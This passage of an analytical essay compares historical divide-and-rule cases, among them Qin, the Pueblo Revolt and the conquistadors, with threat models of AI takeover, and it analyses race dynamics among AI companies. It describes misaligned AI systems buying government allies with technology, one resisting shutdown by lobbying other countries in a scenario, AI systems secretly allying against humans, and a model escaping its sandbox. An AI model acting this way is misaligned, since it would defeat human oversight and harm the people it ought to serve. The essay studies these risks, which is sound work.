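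Unity did not last after the victory. Po'pay wanted people to give up everything Spanish, including crops and livestock that many had come to like, and he lost most of his authority within about a year. The towns split into hostile groups and fought each other while drought and raids continued. Otermín failed to retake the province in 1681. In 1692 Diego de Vargas marched in with a small force and offered pardons, and many towns submitted without a battle. When he brought settlers the next year, he had to storm Santa Fe, and warriors from the Pueblo town of Pecos helped him. He put down another revolt in 1696.

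The revolt still brought lasting gains. The Spaniards did not restore the old tribute system, and they interfered less with Pueblo ceremonies. The Hopi, furthest to the west, never came back under Spanish rule. Much of what historians know about the planning comes from Pueblo captives whom Otermín questioned in 1681. The captives had reason to blame Po'pay and say they had been forced to join, so they may have exaggerated the death threats.

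### What made unity possible?

Five things might explain why Napoleon's enemies and the Pueblos succeeded, at least for a time, while Qin's neighbours did not.

| Possible condition | Against Qin | Against Napoleon | Against Spain in New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to learn | over a century | about 20 years | 82 years |
| Secret communication | little sign of it | not essential | runners with knotted cords |
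| Enforceable shares | none known | quotas and subsidies from 1814 | threats against towns that refused |
| Paymaster or leader | one general, in 247 BC | Britain | Po'pay and other leaders |
| No stronger local enemy | only after 284 BC | yes, though rivalries remained | yes, though Apaches raided |

Time seems to have helped in Europe, where governments had seen what happened to states that fought alone in 1806 and 1809. But Qin's neighbours had the most time and did worst. Time helps only if the losers of one war can still fight the next, and Qin made sure they couldn't. Having more time also helped Qin's rulers learn which officials to bribe.

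Secrecy mattered a great deal to the Pueblos because the Spaniards lived among them and could have arrested the organisers. Private messages also helped players resist in Cason and Mui's experiments. States with their own armies had less need for secrecy. In 1813 Napoleon knew the allies' general intentions, but this helped him little. Qin's enemies could send envoys to each other freely, and their alliances failed for other reasons.

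The Treaty of Chaumont is the clearest example of enforceable shares, but the allies had won their biggest battle before they signed it. The Pueblos had no quotas. They used threats, and killing priests may have worked better than quotas, because a town that had killed its priest could expect Spanish revenge whatever it did next. In the stag hunt, if revenge lowers the value of submission from 2 to 1, each polity needs to see only a 25% chance that the other will resist, rather than 50%, before it resists too. This also helps to explain the Spanish reconquest of 1692, when Vargas's pardons made submission attractive again.

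Subsidies weren't enough either, since Britain had also subsidised the earlier coalitions that collapsed. Money holds an alliance together only if the enemy can't offer more, and Qin could often spend less by bribing a single minister. The Pueblos united without subsidies, but they had leaders, as did the Chinese alliance of 247 BC, the only one against Qin with a unified command. A coalition that depends on one person is easy to damage, though. Qin used a rumour to get the alliance's general removed, and when the Pueblo leader Po'pay lost his authority, nobody else held the towns together.

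The lack of a stronger local enemy fits the cases better, if "stronger" means more threatening than the outsider. Qin benefited for decades because Qi looked more dangerous, much as Cortés benefited from Tlaxcala's fear of the Mexica. Prussia and Austria were old rivals too, but by 1813 each had more to fear from Napoleon than from the other, so they could postpone their quarrels without settling them. Even so, after 284 BC no state in China was more dangerous than Qin, and its neighbours still didn't unite. This condition removes one obstacle to uniting but doesn't reduce free-riding, bribery or fear.

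A simpler explanation, that people united when the enemy was weak enough to beat, fits all three cases about as well. Fiammenghi argues in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* that other states oppose a power as it grows, but join it once no combination of them could defeat it. Qin passed that point and never fell back below it. Napoleon seemed to have passed it by 1812, when Austria and Prussia marched with him, but he fell back below it when he lost his army. The Spaniards in New Mexico were weak enough to beat, with perhaps 170 men who could bear arms.

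In the stag hunt, suppose two allies who fight together win only 40% of the time. Joint resistance is then worth 1.6 on average, less than the 2 from submitting, so neither fights even if each trusts the other completely. If their chance rises to 75%, joint resistance is worth 3, and each will fight if it is at least two-thirds sure of the other. On this view, the allies who defeated Napoleon united in 1813 partly because he was weak. But weakness alone didn't determine whether people united. The Spaniards had been few in New Mexico for 82 years before the revolt of 1680, and Vargas's force in 1692 was also small.

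## Could advanced AI gain power by dividing people and states?

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control over human affairs against people's wishes, and people could no longer reverse it. One objection to worrying about this is that an AI system would start with no army, no territory and very little money, so it would seem to need almost magical technology to overpower the rest of the world. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, answered that the conquistadors had no such technology and needed only enough of an advantage to win some battles and attract allies.

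In 2023 the researcher Carl Shulman gave a reason why governments might become such allies. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that an AI could offer advanced technology to states that had fallen behind, and that each might accept for fear that another would. Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. A newcomer can take control of a region without being stronger than all its polities combined, if it can recruit some of them.
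2. An advanced AI system with aims of its own would have something to offer that some people or governments badly want.
3. Some would accept, because they fear a human rival more than the AI or expect someone else to accept if they refuse.
4. Each deal would add to the AI's power, until it no longer needed its partners.
5. Those who had refused would not unite in time to stop it.

Tlaxcala, Bone and Chu all accepted offers of roughly this kind from human newcomers. Whether an AI would make such an offer depends on its aims, and the argument assumes that these conflict with people's, which researchers call misalignment. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* also explicitly assumes that the AI systems coordinate with each other.

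### Afonso de Albuquerque and the missing failures

Kokotajlo's least familiar example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander. In 1506 he helped his king plan to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade and shut everyone else out of it. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. Like Cortés, he used local quarrels. Timoja, a Hindu sea captain, urged him to attack Goa, then held by the Muslim sultan of Bijapur, and brought men to help. Afonso took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511.

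In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk later in 2020, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The newcomer can start small and gain allies for the next battle with each victory, so it does not have to beat all its rivals at once.

Kokotajlo uses only three cases, and he anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He says he began with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted a third conqueror like them in the same period, and found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching. This is better evidence than three hand-picked cases, but he was still looking for successes. Afonso's attack on Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513, the year Kokotajlo says Afonso completed his plan. A Chinese fleet drove Portuguese ships away from the coast near Guangzhou in 1521, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out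 against Spain until 1697.

Some readers objected that disease explained the conquests better than diplomacy did. Kokotajlo first conceded that his lesson might apply only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Afonso is his best evidence, because neither plague nor civil war helped him. But Afonso wanted ports, while Cortés and Pizarro wanted empires, so these cases can't show that a small force could take a whole empire that disease hadn't weakened.

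The small size of Cortés's Spanish force is also misleading, because by Kokotajlo's own estimate native allies made up 98% of the army. A commenter on the talk raised the same objection as many historians, that the "natives" were never one side. On that view, the fall of Tenochtitlan was a regional war in which a small foreign contingent came out on top, which is better evidence that small forces can profit when large ones fight than that they can beat large ones. Kokotajlo imagines AI takeover in a similar way, with people who have AI advisers defeating people who don't, and the advisers becoming the real rulers by the end.

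Kokotajlo also offers a guess, which he calls non-expert, about why the Europeans could divide others despite being divided themselves. He suggests that the Spaniards and Portuguese, unlike the peoples they met, had encountered and conquered strangers before, so they were better at judging which promises they could break. An AI would have no experience of conquest, but he thinks greater intelligence might serve it just as well.

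### Three ways to divide over AI

People could divide over AI in at least three ways, and only one of them needs an AI that is trying to divide them.

Companies and states may fail to restrain AI development together, even if they would all prefer to go more slowly, because each gains by going faster whatever the others do. Shulman describes firms within months of each other, each of which can take a risk for profit or let a competitor take it. The Māori groups that bought muskets were in the same position, and nobody had to set them against each other.

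The people whom AI harms may also fail to unite. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models the quarrel between people who care most about present harms, such as artists and writers losing work, and those who care most about future harms. In the model, current victims need future victims to realise that they are in danger too, and future victims are more likely to help if they think resistance can succeed. The bystander in Che and colleagues' work needs the same two beliefs before it will join a neighbour's defence.

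A different split occurs when people hand power to AI systems to beat human rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states will want AI that serves their own interests, and that states that do not pursue power are likely to lose influence to those that do. The same can happen inside a country. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that leaders who now depend on the cooperation of soldiers and officials could replace them with AI systems that always obey. Tlaxcala's council likewise saw the Spaniards in 1519 as a weapon that might end its deadlock with the Mexica. If the AI stays obedient, though, the result is a conquest by people rather than an AI takeover.

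The remaining possibility is a bargain with an AI that pursues its own aims. This is divide and rule in the strict sense and resembles Qin's offer of land to Chu or the Dutch alliance with Arung Palakka.

| Split | What drives it | Nearest precedent | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of restraint | each gains by building faster, whatever others do | Māori purchases of muskets | limits that others can check, with penalties |
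| Handing over power | fear of a human rival | Tlaxcala's alliance against the Mexica | settling or postponing the rivalry |
| Bargaining with an AI | a better offer than joint refusal, or fear that others will accept | Qin's offer to Chu | a better counter-offer, or assurance that others will refuse |

The same distrust can produce all three. If the great powers trusted each other enough to develop AI cautiously, a misaligned system would be less likely to exist, and fewer governments would be desperate for its help.

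### An offer to those who have fallen behind

In Shulman's example, the United States and its allies lead in AI, and a misaligned system approaches governments that are behind or out of favour. It offers them the technology to catch up in exchange for machines and workers under its control. It could deliver something useful at once, so a government would not be relying wholly on promises. It could also point out that if the government refuses, the leading countries will pull further ahead or another country will take the deal.

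Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept a "faustian bargain". Shulman replied that the AI could make respectable arguments. It could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had no wish to harm anyone and that treating its helpers well afterwards would require very little of it.

A government could rationally accept such an offer. Suppose that refusing is worth 10 to a lagging state if the AI fails to find enough allies elsewhere, but only 2 if the AI finds them. Accepting is worth 10 if the AI keeps its promises and 0 if it breaks them. Thirty other states have received the same offer, and each is independently 5% likely to accept. If the AI needs only one ally, it has a 79% chance of finding one among them, so refusing is worth about 3.7. If the state thinks the AI is only 40% likely to keep its promises, accepting is still worth 4, so the state does better to accept.

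If the AI needs five allies, its chance of finding them falls below 2%. Refusing is then worth nearly 9.9, and the state should refuse unless it is about 99% sure that it can trust the AI. The result therefore depends heavily on how many allies the AI needs. Shulman thinks the number could be small, because an AI that makes its allies much stronger needs fewer of them. The calculation also treats the thirty decisions as independent, but one acceptance would probably frighten other governments into accepting.

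AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from early 2026, shows how a rival might respond to such an offer. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped its lead author, who signs as Steven, choose the events. In the story, the American government orders a misaligned system called Agent-4 to be shut down. Agent-4 then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It admits that they have reason not to trust it, but says they should trust the United States even less. It promises that they can watch everything it does and switch it off whenever they like.

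The United States threatens trade restrictions against any country that accepts. It also sets aside 15% of its AI computing capacity for countries that open their data centres to inspection. Its closest allies agree at once. More than a dozen other countries, including Russia, Brazil and India, refuse and start using Agent-4, because the American offer would leave them dependent on the power they fear. Tlaxcala faced a similar problem when the Mexica offered it salt and cloth in 1520.

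The scenario is fiction, and its writers could have made those countries choose differently. Kokotajlo himself found the story a bit too fast and optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's simulation exercises. Those exercises are weak evidence of what governments would do, because they are designed by people who already take the danger seriously. The story does show a real weakness in counter-offers, which is that a government may reject generous terms because of who offers them.

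### Could an AI be held to its side of a bargain?

Arung Palakka benefited from working with the Dutch because they continued to need him. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses bargaining theory to examine whether AI would continue to need people. In John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, two parties choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal.

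Suppose people and AI systems can produce 100 together, people can produce 20 alone, and the two sides split any gain from cooperation equally. If the AI systems could produce 20 alone, cooperation would add 60, and each side would get 50. If the AI systems could produce 75 alone, cooperation would add only 5, and people would get 22.5. If they could produce 80 alone, cooperation would add nothing. People may end up with less than 20, since that figure assumes the AI systems would leave them the land and energy they need to produce it.

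*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues, more hopefully, that even a hostile and much stronger AI would take only part of what people make, because people who lose everything stop producing. People could threaten to make no more than they need to live on. This protects them only if the AI wants what they produce. Spanish and Dutch conquerors wanted tribute, labour and trade. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies design AI to do what people do, and compares it to an invasive species that takes over an occupied niche. If this is right, an AI would have less use for the people it ruled than those conquerors had for their subjects.

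An AI's power may also grow quickly, which makes its promises harder to believe. Goldstein applies Fearon's account of war here in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024). Suppose people and an AI are dividing something worth 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and the AI has a 30% chance of winning a war today. The AI expects 20 from a war and people expect 60, so both sides prefer any deal that gives the AI between 20 and 40. If the AI's chance of winning later rises to 80%, it will expect 70 from a war, and people will keep at most 30. The AI can't credibly promise today that it will still accept 40 then. People who foresee the change may prefer to fight at once and expect 60. Goldstein therefore suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, among other remedies.

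A government that allies with an AI against other people faces the same shift in power. Receiving its reward in advance protects the government only if it can use the reward without the AI's help. A new design for a power station might qualify, but a defence system that only the AI can run would leave the government more dependent on the AI.

### A newcomer that its hosts built

Cortés arrived with his own ships, horses and weapons, but an AI system runs on machines that a company owns, in a country whose government can order the company to stop running it. The people it might threaten can therefore act before it has any allies, and a single company or government may be able to do this alone. No earlier group of neighbours began with such an advantage over a newcomer.

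But hosts don't always use this power. Tlaxcala spared the defeated Spaniards in 1520 because it wanted allies against the Mexica. A company or government might likewise keep running a system it distrusts because it fears a rival, especially if the system also earns money. The hosts' advantage also shrinks as the system spreads. Once copies are running in ten countries, all ten may have to shut them down. As in a stag hunt with ten players, each government then has to be very confident that the others will act before it gives up its own copy.

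Governments today can also negotiate within hours and sign treaties that provide for inspections. Quick communication should do more to reduce distrust than to stop a race, where a government can gain by making false promises. Treaties can add penalties for breaking those promises, but even by the more hopeful estimates, states have honoured their alliances only about two thirds to three quarters of the time.

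The historical record ought to help too. If Kokotajlo is right that the Europeans won partly through experience, then governments that can read about Tlaxcala and Peru are better prepared than the people who lived there were. Patel's disbelief that anyone would take the bargain reflects this knowledge. However, AI companies train their models on the same books, and Qin conquered its neighbours even though they had watched it break promises for generations.

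Cortés couldn't help Tlaxcala and the Mexica against each other at the same time, but an AI could serve two rivals at once because it can be copied. A government that accepts an AI's help to get ahead should ask what would stop the AI from making its rival the same offer. If both accept, neither gains an advantage, much as early buyers of muskets lost theirs once their rivals had muskets too. This makes the bargain less appealing to a state that wants to dominate, but it does little to reassure one that only fears being left without the technology.

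### One model in many countries

A conqueror's reasons for attacking one town might not apply to the next. But if hospitals, banks and armies in many countries use the same AI model, a dangerous fault in one place is probably present in all of them. This links the countries' fates, and in Che and colleagues' model of the first attack, linked fates make a bystander more willing to join the defence.

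The bystander still has to recognise that the fault is shared. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found large-scale coordination among OpenAI's agents during an attack on another company that summer. Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. But it involved only one company's agents in that company's test, so a government or a competitor could also blame it on that company's carelessness.

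Suppose a bystander puts its own risk of a serious incident at 10% if one company's carelessness caused an earlier incident, and at 90% if the cause was something common to all advanced models. If it considers carelessness 70% likely, it would estimate its overall risk at 34%. In the main example of Che and colleagues' model, the bystander joined only above 60%, so here it would have to think a common cause more than 62.5% likely. An investigation that identifies the cause could therefore do more to bring governments together than another incident whose cause remains in dispute.

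Sharing a model also makes resistance more harmful to those who resist. A country that relies on it for most of its public services would suffer badly from switching it off, even if it fully understood the danger. In the same example, if the loss from joining the defence rises from 0.4 to 0.7 of the loss from conquest, the threshold rises from 60% to 90%. Wide deployment gives governments a common interest in acting, but also a strong reason to delay if they come to depend on the model.

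### Would the AI systems be united?

AI systems might also divide. The blog Bayesian Investor contrasts two expectations about a world with many powerful AI systems. The book *Gaming the Future* expresses the hope that different systems would check each other, as the branches of government do under the American constitution. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects them to cooperate so well that they would act as one.

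Copies of the same model wouldn't necessarily unite. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that a copy with different instructions may have very different goals, and that AI agents unsure of each other's intentions would hedge and protect themselves, as people do. But they could still make deals where their goals overlap. For example, two agents that want different flights may both be fairly content if some flight gets booked.

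*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that very capable systems wouldn't need to negotiate. Each would know how the others reason, conclude that they would all reach the same decision, and choose to cooperate and share the gains honestly. This might work between near-identical copies. It is much less certain between systems with different training, because a system that expects its partner to cooperate still has an incentive to cheat, unless their choices are linked so that if one cheats, the other does too.

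In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two misaligned systems stay loyal to each other because neither can manage alone. Each would like to cooperate only while it is useful and then seize power for itself. Later they secretly agree with the Americans' AI to divide the resources of outer space. The governments that trusted the AIs learn too late that the agreement leaves them out.

People might be able to break up an alliance of AI systems. In July 2025 Finnveden and Davidson debated this in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post about an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo's group. Finnveden suggested that AI systems with separate histories might all turn out misaligned, then join forces against humanity and share the gains. Davidson asked why they would deal with each other rather than with some group of people. A single system that sided with people could expose the rest. People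 could also make their offers openly and back them with courts and laws they meant to keep, whereas AI systems plotting to break the law would have little reason to trust each other. Davidson added that successful revolutionaries often turn on one another.

This would make people the ones who divide and rule, with the AI systems in the position of Miantonomi's allies. If five different systems could join a plot, and each has a 20% chance of preferring a deal with people, the chance that at least one reports the plot is 67%. If all five are copies that decide alike, the chance is only 20%. A variety of AI systems would give people more potential informers, but also more systems that might be misaligned.

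Finnveden favoured trying to make such deals but doubted that they would reliably prevent a takeover. People probably wouldn't offer a large share of all future resources, and an AI that wanted a lot might get more from its fellow plotters. The plotters could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the victory, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. People might also be unable to judge which of two AI factions was telling the truth if the systems became much more capable than they were. Even if a generous offer would prevent a takeover, Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that people would make such an offer.

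Davidson accepted that very capable AI systems would probably be better than people at pursuing useful deals, but argued that a few people could make an offer without waiting for everyone to agree. A small payment might satisfy an AI that valued its first resources much more than additional ones. Finnveden agreed about the payment, but replied that a few individuals would struggle to give an AI legal rights that nobody could later take away. People would then have a commitment problem too, because they would no longer need the informer once the plot had failed.

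Rivalry among AI systems might also protect people without any deal. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues that if people can move from one AI's territory to another's, an AI that takes too much from them will drive them away and lose future income. This protection again depends on the AI wanting what people produce, and on the rivals not agreeing to stop people from leaving.

Disunity among newcomers does not always save the people they threaten. Kokotajlo notes that Spaniards fought each other during the conquests of both Mexico and Peru, and both conquests still succeeded.

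## Are governments and AI companies acting together now?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of why rivals fail to restrain AI development. It examines how much care competing teams take when being careful slows them down.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the rules. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it avoids disaster if it builds the AI. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. A disaster leaves every team with 0. In the original model, a team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a team gets 0 from a rival's safe victory, the same as from a disaster.

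Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the rival can overtake it by choosing just under 0.3, which gives the rival almost a 30% chance of the prize instead of none. To stay in front, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can stay in front with a safety level of 0.4, because the rival would gain nothing by choosing 0.2 to overtake it.

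The table gives the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

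More competitors make disaster more likely, mostly because they narrow the gap between the two most capable teams. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because none of them can tell whether cutting safety would change the result. But a team that already knows its own capability may become more careful when it learns the others', because a leader that sees a wide gap can slow down and still win.

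AI companies are not in that position. They can compare their systems' test scores, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The model also gives the teams no way to make an agreement, so it can show what happens if they don't cooperate but not whether they could.

### Which game is the race?

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the case for racing, even assuming that nations should follow their own interests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

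Much depends on how dangerous the race is. In the next table, *r* is the chance that racing ends in a disaster that leaves both sides with 0. The other numbers are invented. A sole winner gets 10, a loser gets 2, and each side gets 6 if both hold back or if they are equally likely to win.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 2(1 − *r*), 10(1 − *r*) |
| **A races** | 10(1 − *r*), 2(1 − *r*) | 6(1 − *r*), 6(1 − *r*) |

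If B races, A does better by racing too, however high *r* is. If B holds back, A gets 6 by holding back and 10(1 − *r*) by racing. So the race is a prisoner's dilemma if *r* is below 40% and a stag hunt if *r* is higher. When *r* is 50%, A should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will. When *r* is 60%, A needs to be only about 44% sure.

Honest disagreement about the danger can do as much harm here as bad faith. If A puts *r* at 60% and B puts it at 10%, B will race whatever A does. A can see this, so it races too.

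*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that fear of coming second makes players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". In the table, that is true only when A is certain that B will race, because both of A's options then carry the same risk.

A race can also change as it goes on, from one in which both sides gain by taking risks to one in which both would do better to play safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which the unsafe choice gives a higher payoff in every round. If no disaster follows, two players who always choose it finish with 68 each, while two who always play safe finish with 59. But unsafe choices add to the risk of losing everything, and once that risk passes about 13%, both players would have done better to stay safe. They may still go on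 making the unsafe choice because its payoff in each round remains higher.

Treaties with penalties are the usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, but *The Manhattan Trap* doubts that any realistic commitment could restrain a state that believes its survival is at stake. If so, persuading governments that the danger from advanced AI is high may restrain them more than threatening sanctions would.

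### Pauses and promises

Rivalry over building AI is not yet evidence that anyone would side with an AI against other people. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want people to stay in control, but their conduct is better evidence than their statements of whether rivals can hold back together.

Many employees of AI companies doubt that governments and companies are acting together. In July 2026, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though they did not ask for an immediate one. People who feared being the only ones to stop would want such an effort.

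OpenAI slowed down alone, after an accident. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was running it. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI dates the pause to September and says it came "at a real competitive cost".

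That September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought it might be hard to get the rivals to agree. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, so pausing some training may have been less of a sacrifice than usual.

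On 29 September six of the companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump, but it did not include a pause. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

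In early November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which AI improves. At the end of the month he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

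The AI Futures Project thinks the delay will achieve much less than that suggests. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

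Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The table shows how far such waits would delay three milestones if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress. The first two columns of results are Lifland's. The last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same group's model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

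| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

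No rival is known to have matched the six-week delay by 5 December. On the day Amodei announced it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing that all leading companies accept limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But Constantin points out that the essay doesn't specify a first limit, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to those that don't.

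Free-riding could explain why nobody followed Anthropic, since its rivals share any benefit from its caution and also gain time. But less than a week has passed, which is too short to judge, and OpenAI had already paused once. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies admit slowing down has drawbacks for them. OpenAI says it wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind, which suggests distrust.

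If Lifland's estimate is right, though, Anthropic loses little by the six-week delay. In that case, the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if restraint threatened its lead. Competitors could also copy the delay without losing much.

People also sincerely disagree about how much caution is enough. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Both may want to slow down, but Amodei would end the slowdown long before Lifland thought it was safe to do so.

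### Encryption and the Pentagon

Anthropic and OpenAI have worked together more easily on security. In 2025 they tested each other's models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic reported that one OpenAI model, o3, was better aligned than its own models, and that two others were easier to misuse. Such results are more informative than a company's opinion of itself, because a company has little reason to invent praise for a competitor. In August 2026 the two joined Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies in calling for "collective action" against AI-enabled hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

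Their models were also finding weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened systems in use. According to a New York Times report that Digg summarised in December, after the companies shared more discoveries with the government, the US National Security Agency asked both to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

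The companies answered on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The two companies did cooperate, but this was an easy case. Both rely on encryption, and neither would sell more by helping criminals to break it, so keeping the findings private doesn't put either behind the other. Pausing the research would have been harder for them. That month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her position reflects partly distrust of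 outsiders and partly honest disagreement about whether stopping would make anyone safer.

The companies did worse at acting together when the US government offered business to one and punished another. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude, its AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the contract protected similar limits, and he publicly opposed the penalty on Anthropic. Some employees of Google and OpenAI wanted a firmer line and, in an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*, accused the government of exploiting each company's fear that another would give in.

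*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the legal dispute over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

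Of these episodes, the Pentagon dispute is the clearest example of competition for favour. Anthropic's rivals shared some of its objections but did not withhold their services to support it, and a customer with several suppliers can easily replace one that refuses. OpenAI may have believed that its contract gave enough protection, in which case the companies disagreed about terms as well as competing for business. Because they were competing for a government's favour, the case shows that a powerful customer can divide these companies, but it is weak evidence that an AI could.

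### The case for continuing to compete

Some people think that racing is the more responsible choice. *Against racing to AGI* describes their two priorities as avoiding any slowdown in one's own AI development and slowing that of competitors. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for the similar reason that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also cites AI's great benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues instead that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

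The race model partly supports the fear of a careless rival. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.8 can choose a safety level of 0.8, while a team that leads by 0.2 can choose only 0.2. A careful company that gives up its lead can no longer choose as much safety, and a team that doesn't want to be careful may win instead.

Whether a careful company should stay in the race depends on how its presence affects the others. Suppose it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, its careless rival has a 50% chance, and the careful company is 70% likely to win. The overall risk is then 29%, and it would rise to 50% if the careful company dropped out. But suppose competition makes both companies cut corners, so that their risks rise to 50% and 60%. The overall risk is then 53%, slightly higher than the 50% risk if the careful company dropped out and its rival no longer needed to hurry.

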